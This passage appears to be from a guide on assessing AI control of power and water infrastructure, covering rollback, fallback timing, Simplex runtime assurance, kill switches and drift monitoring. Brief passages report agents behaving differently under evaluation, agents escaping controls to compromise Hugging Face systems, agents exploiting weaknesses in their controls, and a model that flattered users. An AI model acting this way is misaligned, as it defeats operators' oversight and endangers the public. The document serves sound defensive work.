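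Millisecond stabilisation fails both timing conditions, because the event is over before an operator has read an alarm. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation here, provided that the system's design and safeguards ensure its safety. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on making AI agents dependable, argues that faster control needs stricter decision rules. These rules should be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same action, and they should keep the system within its physical limits by construction. Engineers must also be able to certify them.

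AI could still have a role in stabilisation. A model could propose settings for the next few hours, an engineer could approve them, and a conventional controller could then apply them in milliseconds. The engineer would have time to consider the settings beforehand, which nobody has during a disturbance. A learned controller that acts directly is harder to justify, and would at least need a simpler device that blocks any command outside fixed limits.

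Load shedding means disconnecting some customers on purpose to save the rest of the grid. Sharma and Pursiainen put large-scale failures under human command because these involve trade-offs that someone has to answer for politically and legally. Some load shedding has to happen within seconds, but people can decide beforehand which areas to disconnect first and which hospitals to protect, and let automatic equipment carry out the plan. If the shortage lasts for hours and the cuts have to rotate between districts, an AI can propose each round and a person can approve it.

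### What the security agencies advise

CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, for reasons of safety and latency. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They don't advise a ban, and they mention small pre-trained models on local controllers that balance loads or maintain a safe state, tasks that leave little time for human approval. Where an AI changes control logic while the plant is running, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. Recommendations from a passive system, such as a maintenance model, can go through the operator's existing process for approving changes.

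Their warning against letting LLMs make safety decisions is stricter. These models can produce plausible but false answers, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different replies. The warning concerns physical safety, so it covers an LLM that decides whether a line is safe to energise but not one that drafts a report on last night's faults.

Human approval doesn't necessarily get round this limit. Suppose an LLM summarises the crews' radio messages and writes that everyone is clear of the line, and the operator approves the switching based on that summary. The operator formally made the decision, but the safety judgement came from the LLM. To judge safety for herself, she would need the crews' own confirmation.

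The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further for AI agents, most of which run on language models. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. Their guidance mainly concerns office IT, but it would make little sense to allow an agent more freedom around a substation than around a payroll system.

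### Surprise, stress and speed

Among the four tasks, the fast ones leave no time for human approval, but people are most needed in unfamiliar crises, where an AI's learned behaviour is least reliable. Sharma and Pursiainen argue for limiting AI's autonomy because of the second problem, which they call systemic surprise.

Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that AI should act only within limits, with people keeping authority over high-consequence decisions. They reason that an AI learns from past data and so copes best with ordinary variation. Infrastructure crises often come from combinations of events that nobody anticipated, and some make sense only afterwards, if at all. In such conditions an AI may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Because infrastructure is tightly connected, a small error can then spread far. Sharma and Pursiainen don't expect better technology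 to remove the problem, since they see surprise as part of how complex systems work.

That last step is the most open to dispute because it rests on general writing about crises and AI failures that doesn't test any model. An AI that reasons well about new situations could be surprised by fewer events, even if some surprises always remain.

A second difficulty, which Sharma and Pursiainen concede, is that people also make worse decisions in a crisis. Under stress and with too much information, they misjudge more often, their attention narrows and they tolerate less complexity. If both people and AI do badly, the AI's weakness is not by itself a reason to prefer the person.

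Sharma and Pursiainen reply that people still have some advantages, because they can interpret an unusual context, reframe a problem, improvise from past experience and make moral judgements. They consider neither people nor AI sufficient alone, so they want to combine the two, supported by simulation training and exercises. Their reply makes it plausible that people add something, but it doesn't establish that a tired person at 3 a.m. will make a given decision better than the AI. Only trials with the infrastructure operator's own staff could provide evidence of that.

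The moral part of the reply is stronger, because it holds even if an AI is better than people at predicting the consequences. If a district has to lose power so that a hospital can keep it, someone should be answerable for the choice, which is a reason for people to set the order of load shedding.

When a crisis is both new and fast, neither side has much to offer. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power in what an expert panel called "the first of its kind ever". The panel meant that excessive voltage had never caused a blackout before (ECO News, *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, 2026). ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected.

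A group of wind and solar plants in Spain disconnected at 12:33:17. Four seconds later, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding acted quickly enough in both Spain and Portugal, but it couldn't stop the collapse because the problem was high voltage and engineers had designed it for a different emergency. No operator could have approved anything useful in those four seconds. An AI trained on past blackouts would have had no example like this one unless its engineers had simulated it.

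For events like this, people have to use their authority in advance. They can decide how voltage control should work, cap the size of any single move by the AI, and set the conditions in which it may act. Outside those conditions, a simpler controller can take over. Caps reduce performance somewhat, as in the simulated grid of Tapia and colleagues, but they work even when nobody foresaw the event.

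### Widening authority and taking it back

An operator doesn't have to fix the AI's authority for good on the first day. It can begin with little and add more as the system proves reliable, an approach called graduated autonomy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand their access and when to cut it back. At the distributor, the steps for feeder switching might look like this:

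1. The AI runs in shadow mode, and engineers compare its plans with what the control room did.
2. It proposes plans, and an operator approves each one.
3. It switches automatically on a few lines, in good weather, when an independent check predicts no overload.
4. It does the same on more lines and in more kinds of weather.

NSTAR in Massachusetts, one of the utilities in the Department of Energy's report, moved from validated to fully automatic switching during the project. The Department notes that full automation typically takes extensive validation and calibration, and it was describing systems whose rules engineers could read.

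Each increase in an AI's authority should require evidence that matches the authority being granted. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) would widen an AI's scope only where there is evidence of bounded authority, failure detection, safe recovery and suitable human control. They call this a rule of thumb, and it has no numerical threshold, but it does rule out expanding an AI's authority just because the model has improved. A new version that plans switching better may be no easier to stop, and Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective.

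The record from the approval stage can also mislead. If operators accept 99% of the AI's plans, the plans may be very good, or the operators may have stopped reading them. The distributor can find out more by having engineers review a sample afterwards without seeing what the operators decided. Agents based on language models may behave differently when they are being evaluated, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, so good conduct under close supervision is weaker evidence of how they will behave without it. A year of single faults in mild weather is also little evidence of how the AI will perform in a storm, when a second line may be down in a section that looks healthy.

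Taking authority away should be quicker than granting it. The distributor can list in advance the events that trigger a reduction, such as a dangerous switching plan, lost sensor communications, a change to the network or a new model version. Any of these should move the AI back at least one step until engineers have investigated. People should decide when the AI needs approval, and the AI should be unable to change its own permissions. The agencies also recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Under ExxonMobil's procedure, a reviewer can lower the allowed level without rating the system's capability again, which removes one reason for delay.

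When an AI's authority is reduced, whatever takes over must be able to handle the work. If a storm causes forty faults in an hour and the AI can no longer act automatically, an operator who is already busy may have to review forty plans. It may be safer to hand routine switching to the old rule-based automation and leave the operator the faults that the rules can't handle. The distributor can only do that if it kept that automation in working order when it bought the AI.

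## Assessing whether the AI can be rolled back

A vendor that advertises "rollback" may mean any of four operations: stopping the AI, restoring an earlier model or configuration, moving control to the fallback, or repairing damage the AI has already done. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, the distributor might reload last month's model in ten minutes, but that would not repair a transformer that had already burnt out.

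| Operation | What must exist beforehand | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI | A switch that works without the AI or the vendor, and a chosen behaviour for the equipment once commands cease | Commands already sent still take effect, or equipment freezes in a bad position |
| Restore an earlier version | Stored copies of the model, its settings and its data connections, which staff have loaded together before | The old version has the same fault, or no longer matches the network |
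| Move control to the fallback | Working automation or a trained crew, with current settings and separate readings | The fallback starts from a state its designers never considered, or fails for the same reason as the AI |
| Repair the effects | A record of every change, plus crews, spare parts and time | Nobody knows what changed, or the damage is permanent |

Stopping the AI partway through a task can cause problems on a live network. If an operator halts the restoration AI after step seven of a twelve-step switching plan, any customers due to be reconnected at step nine stay without supply. The distributor has to decide beforehand whether a stop freezes the plan, completes it or reverses it, and the right choice may differ from step to step.

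The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that agents should fail safe by default, which they take to mean stopping and referring uncertain cases to a person. That is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, but when an agent at a pumping station stops, the fallback also has to start.

TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a "session quarantine", which suspends one problematic task without crashing the agent. Rollback tools might then return altered files or database records to a known safe state. The distributor could use both for an agent that schedules maintenance crews, but neither would reopen a switch that has already closed.

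Restoring an earlier version takes more than a copy of the model, because the restoration AI also depends on a network map, alarm thresholds, sensor calibrations and the software that supplies its data. Last month's model may misread this month's data format. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping versions so that operators can return an agent to behaviour known to be good. But staff only know that a version was good on the network as it was when that version ran. If a solar farm joined the network in April, the March version has not run with it. Staff also need some idea of what caused a fault before they choose to roll back, since if the cause is a broken sensor, an older version would use the same bad readings.

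The fallback can fail when staff switch to it. At the pumping station, if the AI has let the tank drop to 15%, the old 40% rule may start every pump at once, and the surge could burst a main. The distributor's rule-based automation also assumes that the switches between neighbouring lines are in their normal positions, but the AI may have moved load around all day and left thirty of them in other positions. Either the rules have to work from any arrangement the AI can produce, or someone has to return the network to its normal arrangement first. CISA and its partners tell operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, and to include the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident procedures.

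Repair crews need to know what happened in the field, and a log of the AI's commands will mislead them if a switch jammed and didn't move. Repair can also take a lot of work even when nothing has broken. If an AI wrongly rated 200 transformers as healthy, all 200 have to be inspected again.

### The timing test

Reversing a mistake through the fallback takes two steps, transfer and stabilisation, so the timing condition for supervising an AI becomes:

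detection + decision + transfer + stabilisation < time to harm.

Transfer means moving control from the AI to the fallback. Stabilisation is the time the fallback then needs to bring the equipment back within its limits. This time is easy to forget because the screen already shows the AI as off.

Suppose the distributor's AI reroutes power through a transformer that can carry the extra load for 20 minutes before heat damages it. The control room takes 2 minutes to notice and 5 to decide. Transferring control to the rule-based automation takes 3 minutes, and the automation takes another 5 to move the load elsewhere. These figures are illustrative.

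2 + 5 + 3 + 5 = 15 minutes

The distributor passes with only 5 minutes to spare. If the shift engineer has to phone a manager and the decision takes 11 minutes, the total rises to 21 minutes, by which time the transformer is damaged. The 20-minute limit can also shrink, since a transformer that is already hot on an August evening may last only 12. The distributor should therefore test slow times for the four steps against a short time to harm, because averages understate the risk. If each step has a 90% chance of finishing within its allotted time, and the steps are independent, all four do so only about 66% of the time.

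The other operations are less effective in this example. Stopping the AI takes a few seconds once someone has decided to do it, but the transformer keeps heating because the switches stay where the AI put them. Loading last month's model might take 10 minutes instead of the 3 for transfer, which brings the total to 22 minutes even if the old model then behaves perfectly. In an emergency, it usually makes sense to move control to the fallback first and restore a model later, once the equipment is safe and engineers have had time to find the fault.

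If the emergency were not an overload but a voltage collapse that nobody could reverse after 30 seconds, the 15-minute procedure would be 30 times too slow. Training wouldn't make it fast enough, because a team working three times as fast would still need five minutes.

Only automatic protection can work here. A relay might detect the low voltage within 1 second and disconnect some load within another, after which the voltage recovers over 10 seconds, for a total of 12 seconds. Deciding to disconnect load takes no time during the event because engineers made that decision months earlier, when they chose the relay's settings. The settings also have to suit the event, which the load-shedding settings in the Iberian blackout did not.

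### How the Simplex architecture works

Protective relays generally act once a measurement has already crossed a limit. The Simplex architecture, a control design from the 1990s, takes over earlier. It lets a controller that nobody can fully verify run the equipment, but only while a simpler one could still recover from its mistakes. The design has four parts:

1. The advanced controller, here the AI, performs best but comes with no proof of safety.
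2. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system within limits from a known range of starting states.
3. The monitor measures the state of the system at regular intervals and works out where the AI's next command could take it.
4. The switching rule passes the command on if the simple controller could recover from the result. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

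The AI can resume control once the system has stayed well inside the recoverable range for a while. Without that delay, control might switch repeatedly between the AI and its fallback.

Engineers don't have to understand the AI for this to work, which explains much of the recent interest. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as the layer of protection during operation, because even good design, testing and verification can't guarantee that a learning system will meet only situations its engineers anticipated. The monitor still relies on testing for its thresholds and on verification for the constraints it enforces.

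The switch to the simple controller must come before the system reaches its limit, because the controller needs time to take effect. Suppose the tank at the pumping station must never fall below 10% full, and in a heatwave it drains by up to 20 percentage points an hour. The monitor checks the level every 6 minutes, and the simple controller needs 30 minutes to get the pumps running and the level rising.

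switching level = minimum level + fall rate × (time between checks + time to take effect)

= 10 + 20 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 22%

If the monitor waited until the tank reached 10%, the tank would be empty by the time the pumps took effect. With the switch at 22%, the AI can let the level fall well below the old rule's 40% while it waits for cheaper electricity.

But suppose the fallback is a crew that needs 90 minutes to arrive and start the pumps. The switching level becomes 10 + 20 × (0.1 + 1.5) = 42%, which is higher than the level at which the old rule started pumping, so the AI can no longer wait for a better price. A slow fallback therefore reduces the AI's benefit even in years when the AI makes no mistakes. The calculation also assumes the tank never drains faster than 20 points an hour, but a burst main would drain it faster.

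A power network has thousands of voltages and currents to watch, compared with a tank's single level, so engineers need a more general way to find the recoverable range. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses barrier certificates, which are mathematical functions that mark a boundary around a set of safe states, with a proof that the system can't cross it while the simple controller is running. The method derives the switching rule from the certificate automatically.

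The test used a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, with a neural network as the advanced controller. The microgrid stayed safe even under adversarial attacks on the neural network, and the switching rule was not overly cautious. The safety proof assumes an accurate model of the microgrid and truthful sensors, so it offers less protection against an attacker who falsifies the readings.

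Verifying the simple controller in advance can be the hardest part, since many good conventional controllers are too complicated to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification. The system accepts a command from the AI only if it also has a checked plan for staying safe afterwards. In one case study, neural networks steering groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide. A grid operator could use the same idea with a conventional optimiser as the backup, provided the checks run fast enough.

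### Results from simulated grids

A safety shield is similar to Simplex but simpler. It blocks dangerous commands but may have no complete controller to take over. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield on a small simulated grid after forcing a line out of service. The shield simulated each proposed command one step ahead and rejected it if a line would overload. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed.

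| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| AI with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level AI with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield alone helped a good deal, but lines still peaked at 14% above their limit. Malik's implementation replaces a blocked command with no action, which can be the wrong choice on a grid that has just lost a line. The two-level version chose from a predefined set of safer actions and hardly needed the shield.

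These numbers deserve little weight. The paper is an unfinished draft, with a placeholder note where two charts should be. On a much larger simulated grid, the AI alone also survived all 200 steps, with almost the same peak loading as the full design. Still, the test gives the distributor a specific question to ask a vendor: what does the equipment do after the shield rejects a command?

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, uses the AI's own uncertainty to decide when to hand control to a conventional optimiser, which calculates settings from a physical model of the distribution network. Several neural networks estimate how well the AI's proposed action will turn out. If their disagreement exceeds a threshold, the situation is probably unlike those in the training data, and the optimiser takes over. To choose the threshold, Zhang collects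 simulated situations in which the AI did much worse than a reference controller, and sets the threshold so that the disagreement exceeds it in all but a small, chosen share of them.

This score was barely better than simple statistical methods at recognising unfamiliar conditions. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases, the best version raised false alarms in 5.8% of familiar ones, against 5.9% for the best simple method. Zhang found a much larger difference in how well the methods identified which unfamiliar cases did harm. The score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the AI's loss of performance, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, while the simple methods had correlations of around −0.2. An operator would care more about the second result, because switching to the fallback on every odd but harmless day would waste part of the AI's benefit.

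Zhang set the threshold with synthetic events such as demand surges and losses of solar power, so the method may miss other kinds of trouble. The switching rule also calculates the AI's action and the optimiser's action from the same description of the network, so false readings could make both wrong. An AI can also be confident when it is wrong, so the distributor would want a monitor that checks voltages and line loadings directly, in addition to one that tracks the AI's uncertainty.

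### CrowdStrike and Ukraine

Two incidents that did not involve AI show how much the four operations can differ in speed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to Windows computers running its software. According to its post-incident review, the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had received it crashed as they started, before they could download the correction. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million devices. On many of them, staff had to start a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and encrypted disks needed a recovery key first. CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, about ten days after the withdrawal.

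If a bad update can disable the device that should receive the correction, a utility with AI devices at hundreds of substations may have to send technicians to each one. It can reduce that risk by updating a few sites first. Each device can also keep its previous version and start it automatically if the new one fails, so that no one has to visit the site.

Ukrainian electricity distributors switched to a fallback quickly after a cyberattack in 2015, but were slow to repair their control systems. On 23 December, attackers took over control-room computers at three distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. The attackers also wiped computers and corrupted devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not rely on their screens to close the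 breakers again.

Crews went to the substations and restored supply by hand. One distributor, Kyivoblenergo, reported that 30 of its substations were disconnected for three hours. The companies' control systems took much longer to recover than their customers' power, and all three companies were still operating under constraints when ICS-CERT published its account in February 2016.

The manual fallback worked because the breakers could still operate locally, the crews knew how to use them, and the attackers had left most of the power equipment intact. A distributor can't assume it would also recover in three hours. Ten crews visiting 30 substations, at 50 minutes per visit including the drive, would need two and a half hours. If the AI had also left 300 switches along the lines in unusual positions, and each took 20 minutes to check and reset, the same crews would need another ten hours.

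### When the supplier controls the rollback

Many AI models run only on their developer's servers, so operators that use them have no copy of their own. When the developer withdraws a version, operators can no longer roll back to it, even if it performed well in tests.

The supplier can also change a model while it is in use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and found that the new version flattered users excessively. The company began a full rollback three days after the release and, by its own account, needed about 24 hours to complete it. A delay of that length may be acceptable for a chatbot, but a control room with 20 minutes to save a transformer would need a way to keep working without the model until the rollback was complete.

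A contract that fixes the model version solves only part of this problem. CrowdStrike's customers could choose to stay on an older version of its software, but that setting did not cover the type of update that caused the crashes. Similarly, an AI supplier could leave the model unchanged but alter the instructions, filters or reference data around it, so the contract should cover those too. It should also require the supplier to keep the old version running after a change long enough for the operator to test the new one.

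Some AI comes built into equipment that the operator bought for another purpose. CISA and its partners note that the AI now built into some operational technology devices may need an internet connection to function. They advise operators to ask whether a product can run on site, or without constant access to the vendor's cloud. They also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

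The operator needs to switch the AI off on a test device and check whether the remaining functions still work, because a menu option that disables the AI is not enough evidence of control. If a controller stops regulating voltage when its AI feature is off, the operator cannot disable the AI without losing the controller, and needs a separate replacement ready.

The fallback may depend on the same supplier as the AI, which would give the distributor much less protection than two systems that fail independently. Suppose the AI and the fallback are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for 0.01% of the year, or about 53 minutes. If half of each one's downtime comes from a cloud service they share, both are down for at least 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours.

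Shared data can be just as harmful as a shared cloud. If a faulty feed reports that a line is carrying no current, the AI and the rule-based automation may both treat the line as spare capacity. Login systems are another easily missed dependency. The fallback may run on a computer in the control room, but staff can't use it if they have to sign in through the cloud service that has failed.

### Stopping an AI agent

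An AI agent can be harder to stop than a single controller. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them. Companies are experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI overhauled its response system after agents escaped their controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe problems.

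The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately after an incident. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that stopping the agent's software may not be enough. The organisation also needs to be able to quickly cut the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model.

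Stopping the software may miss a second copy on another machine, but cutting that copy's connection to the model prevents it from getting further decisions. Cutting network access prevents commands from reaching equipment, even if the agent is still running. Neither cut can recall a command that a substation has already received.

The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, access credentials that expire quickly. Staff can then revoke one agent's access without locking out operators or the fallback, which makes a clean stop easier. The NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the technical controls around them, so the stop control should be somewhere the agent can't change it.

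The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no external network at all, with the model hosted locally. Another reason the strictest level would suit a substation is that a supplier couldn't remotely withdraw a model running on the operator's own hardware. But the operator would have to maintain that hardware and install updates itself, which a small utility may not be able to do.

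The advice is for organisations in general, so an electricity distributor also has to check whether its fallback depends on the network connection that staff would cut in an emergency stop. If the fallback receives its readings through that connection, the stop disables it along with the AI.

### Evidence to request

A vendor's statement that it supports rollback answers none of this. For each function the AI performs, an assessor should ask the operator for:

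- **Timings.** The operator should have measured detection, decision, transfer and stabilisation, including the slowest results and at least one night shift. An engineer should have calculated the time to harm separately, for a hot day or whatever conditions make it shortest.
- **Stop behaviour.** A demonstration should show what the equipment does when the AI stops halfway through a sequence, and again when the vendor's connection fails.
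- **A restored version.** Staff should have loaded an earlier model with its matching settings and run it on current data. A backup that nobody has opened is poor evidence.
- **Fallback conditions.** Test records should cover awkward starting states that the AI can create, such as a low tank or switches in unusual positions. They should also give the date when someone last updated the fallback's settings.
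- **The switching rule.** If the system uses Simplex or something similar, the operator should be able to state the recoverable range and the worst disturbance it allows for. Logs should show how often control switched and whether the simple controller recovered each time.
- **Shared dependencies.** A diagram should trace the power, network links, data feeds, cloud services and logins that the AI and the fallback use.
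- **Supplier terms.** The contract should say who can change or withdraw the model, how much notice they must give, and which AI features the operator can disable by itself.
- **A repair plan.** The operator should estimate the crews, spare parts and hours it would need after the AI's worst credible action, without assuming that its computers still work.

The assessor should ask to see the staff on shift transfer control of a function from the AI to its fallback once during the assessment, on equipment where a mistake would be harmless. If the operator can't show that the fallback takes over before harm would occur, the AI shouldn't have authority to act alone on that function.

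## Assessing whether failures will be noticed in time

In the transformer example, the distributor had 5 minutes to spare, assuming it noticed the problem within 2 minutes. If noticing took 8 minutes, the fallback would finish too late. So an assessor needs evidence that the distributor would notice a failure quickly, including one that leaves every screen looking normal.

### The monitoring chain

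Noticing a failure in time depends on a chain of seven things: an inventory of AI components, a log of their inputs and outputs, a separate identity for the AI's actions, physical measurements that don't pass through the AI, thresholds, an alarm, and a person assigned to respond.

Staff can't monitor an AI component they don't know about. CISA and its partners advise operators to list their AI components and anything that relies on them, so the distributor's list should include the crew-scheduling software that uses the AI's fault locations. Many utilities may lack such a list. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that New York's regulator had ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because the extent of that use "remains unclear".

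The list should also record what each component can change. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Among AI deployments already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents weren't sure about another 26%. Such a deployment typically involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an equipment vendor, and no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands. The list can expose that gap in documentation, but it can't show whether the AI works well.

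A log of inputs, outputs and times lets engineers work out afterwards why the AI recommended a switch, but it doesn't show whether the inputs were correct. If a sensor reports zero current on a loaded line, the log will record zero.

CISA and its partners want logs to identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the AI or an operator carried out a switching action. In *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl*, Geller (2026) reports that three-quarters of organisations say they don't fully oversee what AI agents and other AI tools do with their accounts. Even if the AI has a separate account, the logs can miss its indirect influence, because when an operator copies the AI's plan into the control screen, only the operator's name is recorded.

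**Independent measurements** show what happened to the equipment. At the pumping station, a float switch that the AI never reads can reveal that the main level sensor has stuck. The switch won't help if both instruments send their readings through the same radio and that radio fails.

In the SANS report, Michael Hoffman recommends checks between the AI and the controller that reject values outside equipment limits, cap how fast values may change and flag anything outside the normal range. He also wants a person to approve safety-related changes. Limits catch extreme commands well but miss wrong commands with ordinary values, such as closing switch 14 instead of switch 41.

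An alarm has to reach someone who knows what to do about it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that each monitoring alert may call for a different action. The distributor should therefore write down, for each alarm, who responds, by when, and whether that person may take authority away from the AI without asking a manager. An alarm sent to an engineer's inbox on a Friday night may satisfy an auditor but not be seen in time.

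### Five ways to be wrong

A monitor that works well for one kind of failure may be useless for another. The examples below are illustrative.

| Failure | At the distributor | What could reveal it | Why staff might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | A current sensor sticks at zero, so a loaded line looks empty | A second sensor, or a check that current into a junction equals current out | A slow error in calibration looks like normal variation |
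| Model drift | Electric cars move the evening peak, and load forecasts get worse | A growing gap between forecasts and measurements | The gap may take weeks to stand out |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A flood disables two substations at once | A test of how far the inputs lie from the training data | Each reading may be normal by itself |
| Manipulated data | An intruder makes an overloaded line look safe | A measurement the intruder can't reach | The false readings may agree with one another |
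| Plausible but wrong output | With correct data, the AI proposes energising a line where a crew is working | A separate check of the proposed action | Nothing about the inputs is unusual |

The distinction matters most for the last two. Zhang warns that attackers can inject false data that evades conventional anomaly detection in control-room systems, and that a small change to familiar-looking inputs can mislead a neural network. In the SANS survey, only 18% of respondents were very confident that their security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. Checking the inputs won't reveal the error in a plausible but wrong plan, so a person or another program has to check the plan itself.

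### Control charts for slow changes

Engineers have long used statistical process control to separate a real change from ordinary variation. Suppose the AI forecasts each feeder's daily peak load. Engineers record the forecast error over a period when the system is working well and calculate the error's mean and standard deviation (its usual spread). A basic control chart raises an alarm when a day's error is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

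If the errors follow a bell curve, a healthy feeder triggers this alarm on 0.27% of days, or about once a year. But with 1,000 feeders, the control room would get almost three false alarms every day. Widening the limits to about 4.7 standard deviations would reduce the total to about one a year. But detecting a sudden shift of three standard deviations would then take about 22 days on average, compared with two days under the original limits.

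*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found the same trade-off in simulated 30-day monitoring cycles. Correcting for the number of tests substantially reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive. A popular measure, the population stability index, which compares the distribution of new data with that of older data, also gave frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 samples. A distributor whose AI makes 2,000 switching recommendations a year collects about 167 a month, so even monthly batches would be below that size.

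The basic chart also has no memory, which makes it slow to find small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

today's sum = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's sum + today's error − 0.5)

Here the error is measured in standard deviations above its normal mean, and the alarm sounds when the sum passes 5. If drift raises the average error by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day and reaches the alarm in roughly ten days, compared with about 44 days for the basic chart. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists CUSUM among the usual drift detectors, along with charts that average past readings, weighting recent ones more heavily. It also distinguishes sudden, gradual and recurring drift, so a single setting won't suit every case.

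*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes some methods with two alarm levels. The software starts saving data at the warning level, then resets the model at the higher level and can retrain it on the saved data. This makes sense for a shop's product recommendations, but on a power network it would put an untested model in charge during a period of trouble. It seems safer there for the warning to start an investigation and for the higher level to reduce the AI's authority.

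These error charts can only be plotted once the right answer is known. For a load forecast, that is the next day, and for a fault location, it is when the crew arrives. If the AI rates a transformer as healthy, it may take years to find out whether it was right. CISA and its partners suggest charting a maintenance model's outputs and looking for outliers in its predictions of downtime, which avoids the wait. But if a model wrongly rated every transformer as healthy, its chart would be steady and the error could go unnoticed.

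Charting the inputs also avoids the wait, but it raises alarms about changes that do no harm. In a hot summer, the model's temperature inputs change, but the relation between temperature and load may not. When thousands of homes install heat pumps, the relation itself changes, and the old model becomes wrong even on days with ordinary weather. *What Changed?* (2026) calls the first kind of change "virtual" drift and the second "real" drift.

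It also warns that running a statistical test again on every new batch of data invalidates the test's stated error rate, because each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. A method designed for continuous checking produced no false alarms in its trials but took 20% longer to detect a change. Those trials used artificial data, so a distributor would need to repeat them on its own records before accepting the delay.

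### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A cumulative sum that takes ten days to reveal a failure is too slow during a flood. Out-of-distribution detection checks each input as it arrives and flags those that differ substantially from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) justifies this check on the grounds that neural networks tend to perform well on data like their training data and worse on anything else.

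One method fits a probability curve to past readings and gives new readings a score that rises as they become less probable. Take two neighbouring feeders whose loads usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Let a and b be their present loads, each in standard deviations from its average:

score = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) ÷ 0.19

The score is 4.2 when both loads are two standard deviations above average, but 80 when one is two above and the other two below. For data that follow a bell curve, only 1% of familiar readings score above 9.2. Separate three-standard-deviation limits would miss the unusual combination because neither load crosses its limit.

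The score doesn't show what caused the oddity, which could be a broken sensor, an intruder, or the AI having moved customers from one feeder to the other an hour earlier. Zhang adds that the approach may work less well on a real network with many readings, because most points in such data tend to lie at similar distances from one another.

Results from infrastructure are scarce. Most of the detectors reviewed in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* came from image classification. Zhang's own detector hardly beat simple statistics at this task, and it ran only on simulated distribution networks, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform in a working control room.

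### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose, for illustration, that the distributor's AI makes 2,000 switching recommendations a year, of which 2 are hazardous, and that a monitor catches 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

real alarms = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

false alarms = 1,998 × 0.02 = 40

The monitor raises about 42 alarms a year, and only 4.5% of them are real. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that it detects 95% of hazardous recommendations and correctly clears 98% of safe ones. Safe recommendations outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the safe ones produces far more false alarms than real ones. At the 5.8% false-alarm rate of Zhang's best detector, there would be about 116 false alarms a year instead of 40.

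If five shift teams share the 42 alarms, each team gets about eight a year and sees a real one every two or three years. Operators will learn from experience that the alarm is usually false, and an operator with several faults on the screen may reasonably leave it until last. More training won't fix this, because the operators have judged the odds correctly.

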